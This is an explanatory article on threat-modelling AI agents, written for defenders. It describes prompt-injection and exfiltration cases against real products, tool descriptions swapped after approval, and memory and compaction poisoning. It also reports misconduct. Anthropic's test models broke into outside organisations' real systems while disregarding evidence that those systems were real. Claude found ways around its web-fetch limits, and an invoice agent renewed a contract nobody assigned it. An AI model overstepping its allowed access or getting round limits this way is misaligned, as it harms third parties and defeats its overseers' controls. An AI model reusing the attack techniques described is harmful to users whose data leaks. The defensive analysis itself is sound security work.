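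OpenAI illustrates the danger with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so the payment passes every check. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody assigned to the agent. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with its task and go ahead.

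The largest completed effect here is a contract that binds the company, and no attacker was involved. A threat model that covered only attackers would have missed it. OpenAI's remedy limits the agent's authority to the task and requires independent approval for new commitments. Routine invoices go through as before, so in this case the protection causes a delay only when the agent tries to do something outside its task.

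The email assistant's reachable surface is the whole mailbox and calendar, plus any email address. Even if the user must approve each outgoing message, the assistant can delete an important email, or move it to a folder nobody opens, before anyone makes another decision. The blast radius also includes data leaks, since an approved reply may contain hidden data. OpenAI similarly points out that when an agent summarises customer cases and drafts responses, requiring approval before it sends a response does not undo its reading of sensitive records or block other permitted ways for data to leave.

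Microsoft recommends ranking risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. It argues that the traditional method, which ranks risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, gives false comfort for systems used on a massive scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. People can deal with rare, severe failures case by case, while frequent failures need automatic controls. By that reasoning, a low injection rate does not lower the ranking of mailbox theft, though it may change how the defender prepares for it.

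### What general frameworks add

Published frameworks can help a team find threats it has overlooked. Four come up often in guidance on agents.

| Framework | What it contains | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, from Microsoft | Six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege | Whether each component and data flow has a familiar weakness |
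| MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit | A catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems | Whether the team has considered attacks already known elsewhere |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a software security foundation | Goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents | Whether risks specific to agents are missing |
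| MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem | Whether the team has left out part of the system |

None of these lists can determine what a company wants to protect or what it would count as a breach, and ticking off every item does not make an agent secure. OWASP has matched its ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, an audited standard for agents, but cautions that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, thinks readers will skip this caveat.

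Schneider, who reviews the security of such systems, makes a more basic criticism, which is that people use STRIDE to check one component at a time and can miss attacks that pass through several. If a team reviews a company's AI assistant this way, every component may pass. The mailbox connection requires authentication, the document search filters what it takes in, access controls protect the model and its instructions, and the tool connectors run only approved tools. An attacker's email can still affect what the assistant retrieves, which changes its plan and then its choice of tool, until private data leaves through a permitted channel. Schneider says attacks like EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot, work through a series of legitimate steps like these.

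The email assistant has the same weakness. It may read a stranger's message, search the mailbox and send a reply, and those three permissions are enough for a leak. The breach condition in its threat model covers this case because it describes an outcome and does not require a faulty component.

Schneider objects to the component-by-component method, but he finds that STRIDE exposes the problem when a team applies it to the whole path of an attack. OpenAI recommends starting with separate components because they are easier to model than a broad system, but it also tells teams to trace the path from untrusted text to a harmful effect. A team can do both, as long as it still traces the whole path after every component has passed.

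Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, show how following the data's path through an agent can change a team's priorities. They extended TITO, a threat-modelling tool, to use MAESTRO's layers, then scanned a representative agent with it. The scan found nine threats across 24 assets and 169 data flows. Four were medium-severity gaps where data passed between components without a check, which teams often postpone fixing. Together, these gaps meant that nothing checked the data anywhere between the user's message and the database. This is a demonstration by the tool's developers, without a comparison to an ordinary review. They also report critical findings in every agent with tools, so a critical rating does little to show which agents are worse.

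Leath and Huang consider drift a bigger problem than poor initial analysis. Drift occurs when developers add a tool, a plugin or a new kind of memory without updating the threat model, so it no longer describes the agent. TITO compares the threats before and after each code change and can block a change that introduces a serious threat. For a one-page threat model, a list of changes that require a new review would serve much of the same purpose. Neither method helps much if an assumption about the agent's surroundings was false from the start.

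### A false assumption in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of whether Claude models could break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, after a wider search of its records, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident with the same cause.

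Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only in a properly contained environment. The tests looked low-risk because nothing inside them was real, but the prompts did not limit where the models could look. A threat model would have needed to list other people's systems as assets and state what protected them if the containment failed.

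OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face's systems because a similar assumption of isolation failed, and that incident led Anthropic to review its own tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company's new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the tests as they run. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the configuration is wrong, whereas telling a model that it has no internet access would then give it a false belief.

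The models' conduct mattered too. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. But by September, it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. When researchers reran parts of one incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

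The false assumption also affected a possible backup, an automated reviewer that reads a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested whether this reviewer would have caught the incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second layer of defence adds little if it takes its facts from the component it is supposed to check. Anthropic's new system for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour the reviewer missed.

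Verifying isolation does not help when an agent is meant to have some access to the web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes a milder set of cases, some involving US government websites. In one group, Claude found ways around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages, so the mistake was to assume that those limits would hold. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company still cut off web access in all its internal tests. Anthropic no longer has to rely on those limits during tests, but the tests lose some of the realism that internet access provides.

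## Sorting inputs by who can write them

Outside testing, a defender can rarely cut an agent off from the web or email, because most agents are built to read what other people write. The defender needs to know which parts of the context an outsider could have written. The threat model already lists what attackers can write, and the defender can check whether that list is complete by taking an inventory of everything that reaches the context.

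### What reaches the context

For each input, the inventory records who can write it, who can change it later and how anyone would notice a change. The table does this for the email assistant, assuming its developer has added long-term memory, tools run by other companies and help from other agents. A tool description covers what a tool does and when the model should use it. Add-on instructions, such as Claude's "skills", describe how the model should do a particular kind of job.

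| Input | Who can write it | Who can change it later | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions | The developer | Anyone who can release a new version | Review each change and keep old versions |
| User's request | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Nobody, if the software stores it unaltered | A login identifies the user, but not the author of pasted text |
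| Tool results | Anyone who can send an email or invitation, or publish a page | The owner of a page or event, at any time | The mail server can confirm a sender, but not that the text is harmless |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool | The same operator, perhaps without notice | Compare each description with the approved copy |
| Add-on instructions | The add-on's author | The author, through an update | Fix the version and review updates |
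| Stored memory | The user, and the agent after reading anything | The agent, in any later session | Record the origin of each entry |
| Summaries of earlier context | A model that has read the whole earlier context | The model, whenever it summarises again | Keep the user's original words |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and anyone whose text it has read | Anyone who can influence that agent | Identify the agent and make an inventory of its inputs too |

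Memory, summaries and messages from other agents are easy to misjudge, because a model writes them and a stranger's text may have influenced it. The origin of add-ons is also hard to establish. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts them with web page scripts, which a browser usually loads from an explicit address over an encrypted connection. An agent has no equally reliable record of where an instruction came from.

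Even the user's request can contain text someone else wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users may unknowingly copy malicious text from an attacker's website. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) treats anything the user pastes as the user's own. This simplifies the analysis but leaves out this attack, which the email assistant's threat model includes.

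### Why papers disagree about the middle class

Wang and colleagues sort inputs into three classes. They call the developer's instructions and the user's request trusted. Tool results are untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the environment they come from. Documents that the agent retrieves from a store and the model's training data are "partially trusted", because most papers trust these two sources but some study attackers who can write to them.

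Part of the disagreement disappears if the defender does not trust the model, because the security argument then holds even if someone has tampered with the training data. Retrieved documents are harder, because a "document store" could be a handbook that three people edit or a copy of the public web. A paper that treats the store as trusted and a paper that attacks it may both be right about the kind of store they describe.

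A monitor has to allow or deny each call, and the label "partially trusted" gives it little basis for deciding. The defender has to divide the data store according to who can write to each part. Wang and colleagues classify text by how it arrives, which can put text from the same writers in different classes. For example, the furniture shop's chatbot retrieves documents to explain the returns policy and calls a tool to look up the price of a sofa. Under the three classes, the policy would be partially trusted and the price untrusted, although the shop's own staff may write both.

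### The furniture shop's chatbot

The shop's chatbot answers questions about opening hours, promotions and assembly. It can also file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that as long as the chatbot's document store holds only internal material, the company could presumably find out which employee had planted an attack there. They also suggest running a detector over the documents if there are too many to check by hand. These measures discourage a dishonest employee but do not make an attack impossible.

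Suppose the shop lets the chatbot read product reviews so that it can say whether customers find a sofa comfortable. Anyone who can post a review can now put text into other people's conversations. When a logged-in customer asks about that sofa, the chatbot reads the review while it can cancel that customer's orders. Before the change, the shop could stop a dishonest customer by limiting the chatbot to the current customer's account. That limit does not protect the victim of a malicious review, because the victim is the current customer. Tracing the reviewer may lead only to a throwaway account.

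The model, tools and permissions have not changed, but more people can now write to the data store. The shop could keep reviews on the product page and out of the chatbot, but the chatbot would then be unable to answer questions about comfort. Alternatively, a second chatbot with no access to orders could answer those questions. This would preserve most of the function but require more development work.

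### What a verified sender proves

An email carries better evidence of its origin than a product review does, because a mail server records who sent it. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents whose next step depends on what they read, trusts the server's record of the sender but not the body of the message. Every source is untrusted by default, and nothing that happens during a run can change that. An administrator can declare a whole source trusted before a run, but only if no attacker can write to it.

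*Trident* gives the user's own calendar as an example of a source that might qualify, but the email assistant's calendar would not, since anyone can send the user an invitation. *Trident* assumes the administrator's declarations are sound, so a mistake in the inventory would undermine its security proofs.

An email from a verified sender can still contain text that someone else wrote. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's message about a team event, and the user asks the agent to deal with it and pay from the team's account. The server correctly identifies Jane as the sender, but the text she forwarded may include an attacker's bank details. The agent can therefore use the verified sender to address a reply, but not to decide which account to pay. *Trident* takes the account number from the company's own vendor records instead. The email can still influence which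 vendor gets the money, but it cannot introduce a new account.

An attacker can sometimes determine which sender address an agent sees, even when the address is accurate. For example, if the agent searches the text of all messages for an invoice, an attacker can write a message that the search will return. *Trident* does not treat such an address as trusted until it has accounted for this influence.

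Verified senders can lose control of their accounts, repeat false information or use agents that strangers have hijacked. A colleague whose identity has been confirmed may also lack the authority to order a payment. After checking who wrote an input, the defender still has to decide what that author may ask the agent to do.

### Memory and summaries

Agents often lose track of where text came from when they copy it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* first described the 2024 attack that used ChatGPT's memory to leak later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the attack partly to misplaced trust in the memory, which was supposed to hold the user's preferences but could also receive text from other people.

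TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* described OpenAI's fix for the Mac app as partial. The fix blocked one way for data to leave, but it did not make ChatGPT's memory a trustworthy input. In Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT wrote lasting instructions into its memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each question.

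If an agent can write to a store after reading untrusted text, an attacker may be able to write there too. *Trident* therefore treats everything written by earlier agent tasks as untrusted at the start of a new task. This stops an old injection from returning as a trusted input. But a genuine preference that the agent saved, such as copying an assistant on travel emails, is also untrusted until the user confirms it.

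Summaries cause a similar problem within a single session. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, the software asks a model to condense the earlier part, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, although a model had written it and other people's text could have influenced it.

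This matters for defences that take their permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, which uses a language model to turn the request into a list of permitted tool calls. They had Progent make a new list for each request, because an agent with a list fixed at the start could complete few later tasks. In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

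When Progent worked from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). The figure was 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote the permissions. Progent never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words. An agent with permissions from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 trials.

A more careful summary would help only with some attacks. In tests with injected instructions, recent models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that mentioned it. They rarely flagged an account number that appeared as ordinary data, because a false account number looks like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any defence that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the defence permits an action using a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability when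 an attacker wrote the record. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>).

Here *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of everything the defence reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The limit holds because the defence's decision depends only on the text, so it can differ between the two cases only as much as the text does. If the attacker imitates a genuine record perfectly, the defence accepts forgeries as often as genuine records.

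The remedy is to keep evidence of authorship outside the text. In Fei and colleagues' design, the software authenticates each user message when it arrives and keeps it unchanged through the compaction. Progent receives only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked sessions, the attacker succeeded seven times without this protection and never with it, and completed tasks rose from nine to 13. The test was small and its agent used an older model, but here better security did not reduce utility. If the user tells the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives, the design cannot help, and somebody has to authenticate the notice.

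Messages between agents can be falsely labelled as coming from a user. When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the first agent writes the request and the software delivers it as a user message. The second agent therefore cannot treat the user label as proof that a person wrote the message.

### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool's server supplies the tool's description. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the risk with a hypothetical finance team that approves an outside service for checking suppliers' bank details. The service's developer later changes the tool's description but not its name, and the team's settings do not require a new approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the service a summary of unpaid invoices along with the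 usual request.

Every action in this example uses a permission the team granted. The team's mistake was to treat approval of the server as approval of whatever its operator might write later. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool description as strictly as changes to the developer's standing instructions.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real attempt from August in which a server offered two harmless text tools with ordinary descriptions. After a user's software had called the tools three times, the server replaced the descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and other credentials. A short test before approval would have found nothing wrong. One GitHub account submitted 23 proposed changes to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes, most of which would have connected the projects to this server. None had gone through GitHub's merge process when Fogel reviewed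 them, so the campaign is evidence of what the attackers intended but not of damage.

Fogel advises the makers of agent software to store a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and to require fresh approval if the definition changes. This method doesn't have to recognise malicious text, which helps because *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) found existing scanners insufficient for detecting malicious servers. But somebody has to review legitimate updates as well.

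A fingerprint also cannot detect a tool that keeps its description and changes its behaviour. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,970 episodes for this problem, pairing malicious tools with safe versions that looked the same from outside. In each episode, an agent made three trial calls: one for a normal response, one to check that identifiers and checksums matched, and one to test the tool in a sandbox. The malicious version became harmful only if the final call contained a hidden combination of settings, such as exporting data with a safety check switched off. A defence then had to accept or reject that call.

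| Defence | Harmful calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ToolShield | 100% | 0% |
| GuardAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Simple classifier, with VISTA-Guard's input | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% |

ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing safeguards, accepted every call, and GPT-5.4 rejected most of the harmless ones. VISTA-Guard, Yan and colleagues' own defence, is a language model trained on episodes of this kind. It reads a structured record of any warnings and inconsistencies in the trial calls, together with the settings of the final call. One version rejected 89.0% of harmless calls when given only the final call, compared with 18.8% when given the full record.

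VISTA-Guard did less well on unfamiliar types of tool, where it accepted 2.4% of harmful calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. It also needs evidence. In one example from Yan and colleagues, two of the three trial calls had already returned warnings about mismatched checksums. A tool that behaved perfectly until the last call would give no such warning. Yan and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. A few good answers are therefore a poor reason to reclassify a tool's results as trusted.

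### The same problem in browsers

A browser with a built-in agent puts many of these inputs in one place. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, divides such a browser into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, such as the one that runs the language model
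- browsing origins, meaning each website where the user has private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' websites and documents

Each tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of unsafe movement. Untrusted text can enter the chat, and so can private data from a website. Data from the chat can change the user's state on a website or be sent to the external network. In one test, a malicious page made the agent log the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Other tests combined an injection with private data and a way to send it out, and leaked information from sites where the user had logged in.

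Sorting inputs by website is not enough, because one site can carry text from many people. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page or latest message, the agent followed the instructions in the message and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. Like the furniture shop's reviews, the message reached the agent through a familiar service. The user had chosen to trust Instagram with private data, but a stranger had written the message.

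Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy, the browser rule that restricts how one website can access another's data. Software would keep a list of the sites and files whose content had entered the chat. The agent could make requests freely if the list were empty, contact only the listed site if there were one, and make no requests at all if there were several. This would stop a page from sending data gathered on one site to another, but it would also prevent the agent from acting on a comparison between two shops.

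The proposed rule would not fully protect the Instagram user either. Trail of Bits notes that the agent could also leak the data through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for using the page. The rule would allow those requests because they go to the only site on the list. An inbox contains both private data and strangers' text, and the inventory has to record both before anyone can decide which tools the agent may use alongside it.

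## Choosing which tools and data to combine

Tools that are harmless on their own can leak data when an agent has them together. Searching an inbox sends nothing to anyone, and fetching a public web page reveals nothing private, but an agent that can do both can send the inbox's contents to a website. The defender therefore has to judge the whole set of tools and data an agent has at one time. Two short rules from 2025, one from the software developer Simon Willison and one from Meta, help with this without requiring predictions of how the model will behave.

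### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three properties that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

Security researchers call this kind of theft exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. It requires all three properties, because the agent must have private data to steal, read untrusted content through which the attacker can instruct it, and be able to send the data out. Removing any one property prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker completely. Attack detectors can't guarantee this, and Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security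 standards.

A single connection can give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. GitHub's official MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. They cannot do this when a user connects tools from several suppliers, because only the user knows which tools are combined.

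### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other kinds of harm. It lists three things an agent may be able to do: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state (for instance, by deleting an email or paying a deposit) or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these abilities within a session. A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or there has to be another reliable check on them.

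Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each permitted pair.

| Permitted pair | Example | How the designers restrict the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's personal details | The user confirms every booking or payment. The assistant opens only addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed. |
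| Untrusted input and external action | A research assistant that fills in forms and sends requests to any website | It runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins and sees little private information beyond the request. |
| Private data and external action | A coding agent that changes a company's production systems | It reads only material that passes a filter on authorship, and people review what the filter wrongly excludes. |

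For an email assistant, Meta describes one option under each pair. The assistant could read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could work without any sensitive data, as in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The first two options would defeat most of the purpose of an email assistant, so in practice designers have to choose how to restrict sending.

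An agent can also change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the context. An injection in one of them could still influence how the agent uses the internal data, and the agent could send that data out if communication were restored. A person needs to check the result before it is emailed. Starting a new session helps only if nothing an attacker influenced carries over.

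### The email assistant's tools

The defender can apply both rules by listing each tool's properties and combining the lists. The table is for an email assistant that can also use the web.

| Tool | Untrusted input | Private data | External action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | Yes, anyone can send an email | Yes | No |
| Read the calendar | Yes, anyone can send an invitation | Yes | No |
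| Look up a contact | No, if only the user adds contacts | Yes | No |
| Fetch a web page | Yes | No | Yes, the address can carry data |
| Search the web | Yes | No | Yes, the query leaves the system |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes |
| Send an email only to the user | No | No | Yes, if opening it loads images from elsewhere |
| Create an event | No | No | Yes, it changes the calendar and may notify guests |
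| Move or delete an email | No | No | Yes, it changes the mailbox |

Inbox search has two of the three properties, so an assistant that only searches and summarises satisfies both rules. Adding web fetch gives it the third. As with the account number in Dongol's example, the assistant can put private data in the address it requests, and the server's owner receives the data even if the page doesn't exist. Because the assistant can leak mail this way without a send tool, removing that tool would take away a main function of the product without preventing the leak.

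Checking tools in pairs is not enough. A tool that reads public reviews brings only untrusted input, a contact lookup only private data, and a send tool only external action. Any two of them satisfy the Rule of Two, but all three together break it. If *P*(*t*) is the set of properties that tool *t* brings, the rule for an agent with tools *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*n*</sub> is

|*P*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*t*<sub>*n*</sub>)| ≤ 2.

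Adding a tool can never reduce this number, so every new connection calls for another check.

The two rules give different results for an assistant that can search and delete mail but cannot send anything or use the web. Under Willison's rule, it is safe from data theft because no data can leave. But it has all three properties in Meta's rule, since an attacker's email could make it delete a message the user needs. The email assistant's threat model lists that deletion as a breach, so Meta's rule is the better fit.

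### Outgoing channels that designers missed

The external action column is the hardest to fill in. Willison has collected cases in which researchers got data out of a product even though its designers had restricted communication or thought a tool could not communicate.

- Notion's agent had a web search tool that accepted addresses as well as search terms, so a search could deliver data to a chosen site.
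- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening the message could load images from an outside server and leak data through the request.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can have an account too.
- Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had expired. The researchers bought it.

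The last two cases show that the safety of an approved destination depends on everyone who can receive data there. The defender therefore needs to ask who controls each destination, as well as who controls each input source.

A tool that cannot compose its own web addresses may still leak data. Claude's tool for fetching web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. But a website's owner can see which of the site's links an agent opens, and a choice among *n* links can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of information, or four bits for 16 links. Researcher Ayush Paul used this kind of leak to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found on fetched pages, so users lost a little function.

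Willison thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest property to remove without making a system much less useful. OpenAI took that approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison likes it because it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI's judgment. Injections can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledges that the setting removes some functionality and suits only people at elevated risk. Removing web access and remote images would limit the email assistant far less than removing its ability to send mail, but the designers would still have to restrict sending in some other way.

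### Where the Rule of Two is too loose

Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and external action as safe. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that an agent with both can do harm even without private data, but adds that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.

He is right if "sensitive systems" has a narrow meaning. Suppose the furniture shop lets an agent read product reviews and post on the shop's public social media account. The agent knows nothing private, but a malicious review could make it insult customers in the shop's name. A designer could argue that the account is itself a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That broader meaning covers this case, but it makes the rule stricter than its name suggests. Any system where a change would do serious harm becomes sensitive, so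 an agent that reads untrusted text can never make such a change unsupervised. The problem doesn't arise in Meta's email example because the agent runs in a test environment, where changes don't matter.

All three properties are also matters of degree. Close friends are more trustworthy than strangers, but a friend can forward a stranger's text, as Jane did with the caterer's message. An assistant that knows only the user's home city puts less at risk than one that can read password-reset emails. A yes-or-no rule ignores these differences, and this helps protect against designers dismissing a small leak that an attacker can repeat. But if applied strictly, the rule would require supervision for almost any useful agent, since most have at least a trace of each property. A reasonable threshold is the breach condition in the threat model, which counts a property if the agent has enough of it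 to contribute to a breach.

A published commentary on *Agents Rule of Two* asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's own stored state, and says this would be crucial for agents that keep notes. The attack on ChatGPT's memory suggests that such changes should count, because limiting each session to two properties offers little protection if an injection can carry over to the next session.

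Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations, spam, excessive permissions or less serious effects of injection, such as false information in an answer. The coding agent in Meta's example could read nothing untrusted and still delete a production database by accident. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

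### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven attacks, so these rules can be compared with actual failures. The table lists the assumption that failed in each attack.

| Product | Assumption that failed | Result | Least-privilege failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link in a reply contains no hidden data | Leaked emails and other private data | Yes |
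| Devin, testing tool | A tool for sharing a test server exposes nothing else | Exposed files | Yes |
| Devin, web and command tools | Tools that reach the internet will not carry secrets | Leaked secrets | Yes |
| ChatGPT memory | Only the user's preferences enter memory | Leaked conversations | In the text only |
| Amp | The agent cannot change its own permissions | Ran the attacker's commands | No |
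| DeepSeek | An uploaded file cannot become code in the browser | Lost control of the account | No |
| Command-line tools | A model's output is only text | Changed the clipboard or leaked data | No |
| ChatGPT Operator | One website cannot direct the agent to the user's account on another | Leaked personal details | No |
| Cursor | A support ticket is safe to process without approval | Leaked secrets and credentials | Yes |
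| Claude Code | An allow-listed command has no outgoing channel | Leaked credentials | Yes |
| A computer-use agent | Web content cannot supply commands to the terminal | Ran the attacker's commands | Yes |

The paper's summary lists an information-flow failure in all eleven cases and a least-privilege failure in six. Its account of the ChatGPT memory attack describes a seventh least-privilege failure. These totals are weak evidence of how often either failure occurs, because the authors chose the cases as representative. Ten of them come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace The Red is among the paper's affiliations. The paper also uses "information flow" broadly enough to include an agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source, as in the case of Devin's testing tool.

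Amp and the computer-use agent ran an attacker's commands, and neither attack needed to leak data, which supports Meta's decision to include changes of state. A designer could not simply remove Operator's browser or its access to the user's logins, because the agent needed both for its ordinary work. The paper also rejects asking the user to confirm every page the agent opens, because users may lack the expertise or patience to decide. The Cursor attack worked only if a developer had switched off approval, either for the ticket system or altogether.

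### Asking a person to approve

Developers often turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

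When Claude Code asks for permission, users approve 97% of requests, but this alone does not prove that they are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they do exercise judgement when a decision seems to need it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, which is a good reason not to let software infer permanent permissions from them.

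To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make automatic approval the default.

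Two studies found lower but still high error rates in everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the assistant asked | Prompts per person | Share of overreaching requests approved |
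|---|---|---|
| About every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Only about actions a model had flagged | 10.0 | 46% |
| According to rules the user had written | 10.9 | 67% |

The written rules let people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant acted. In the group that saw every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. That may have been reasonable, since an actual user might welcome the call. But 35% also let the assistant read private messages it did not need.

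*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the report contains. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

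| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but roughly doubled the time per decision. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain, because the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. At 33 seconds each, 20 approvals a day would take a user 11 minutes, and almost a quarter of the unsafe requests would still get through.

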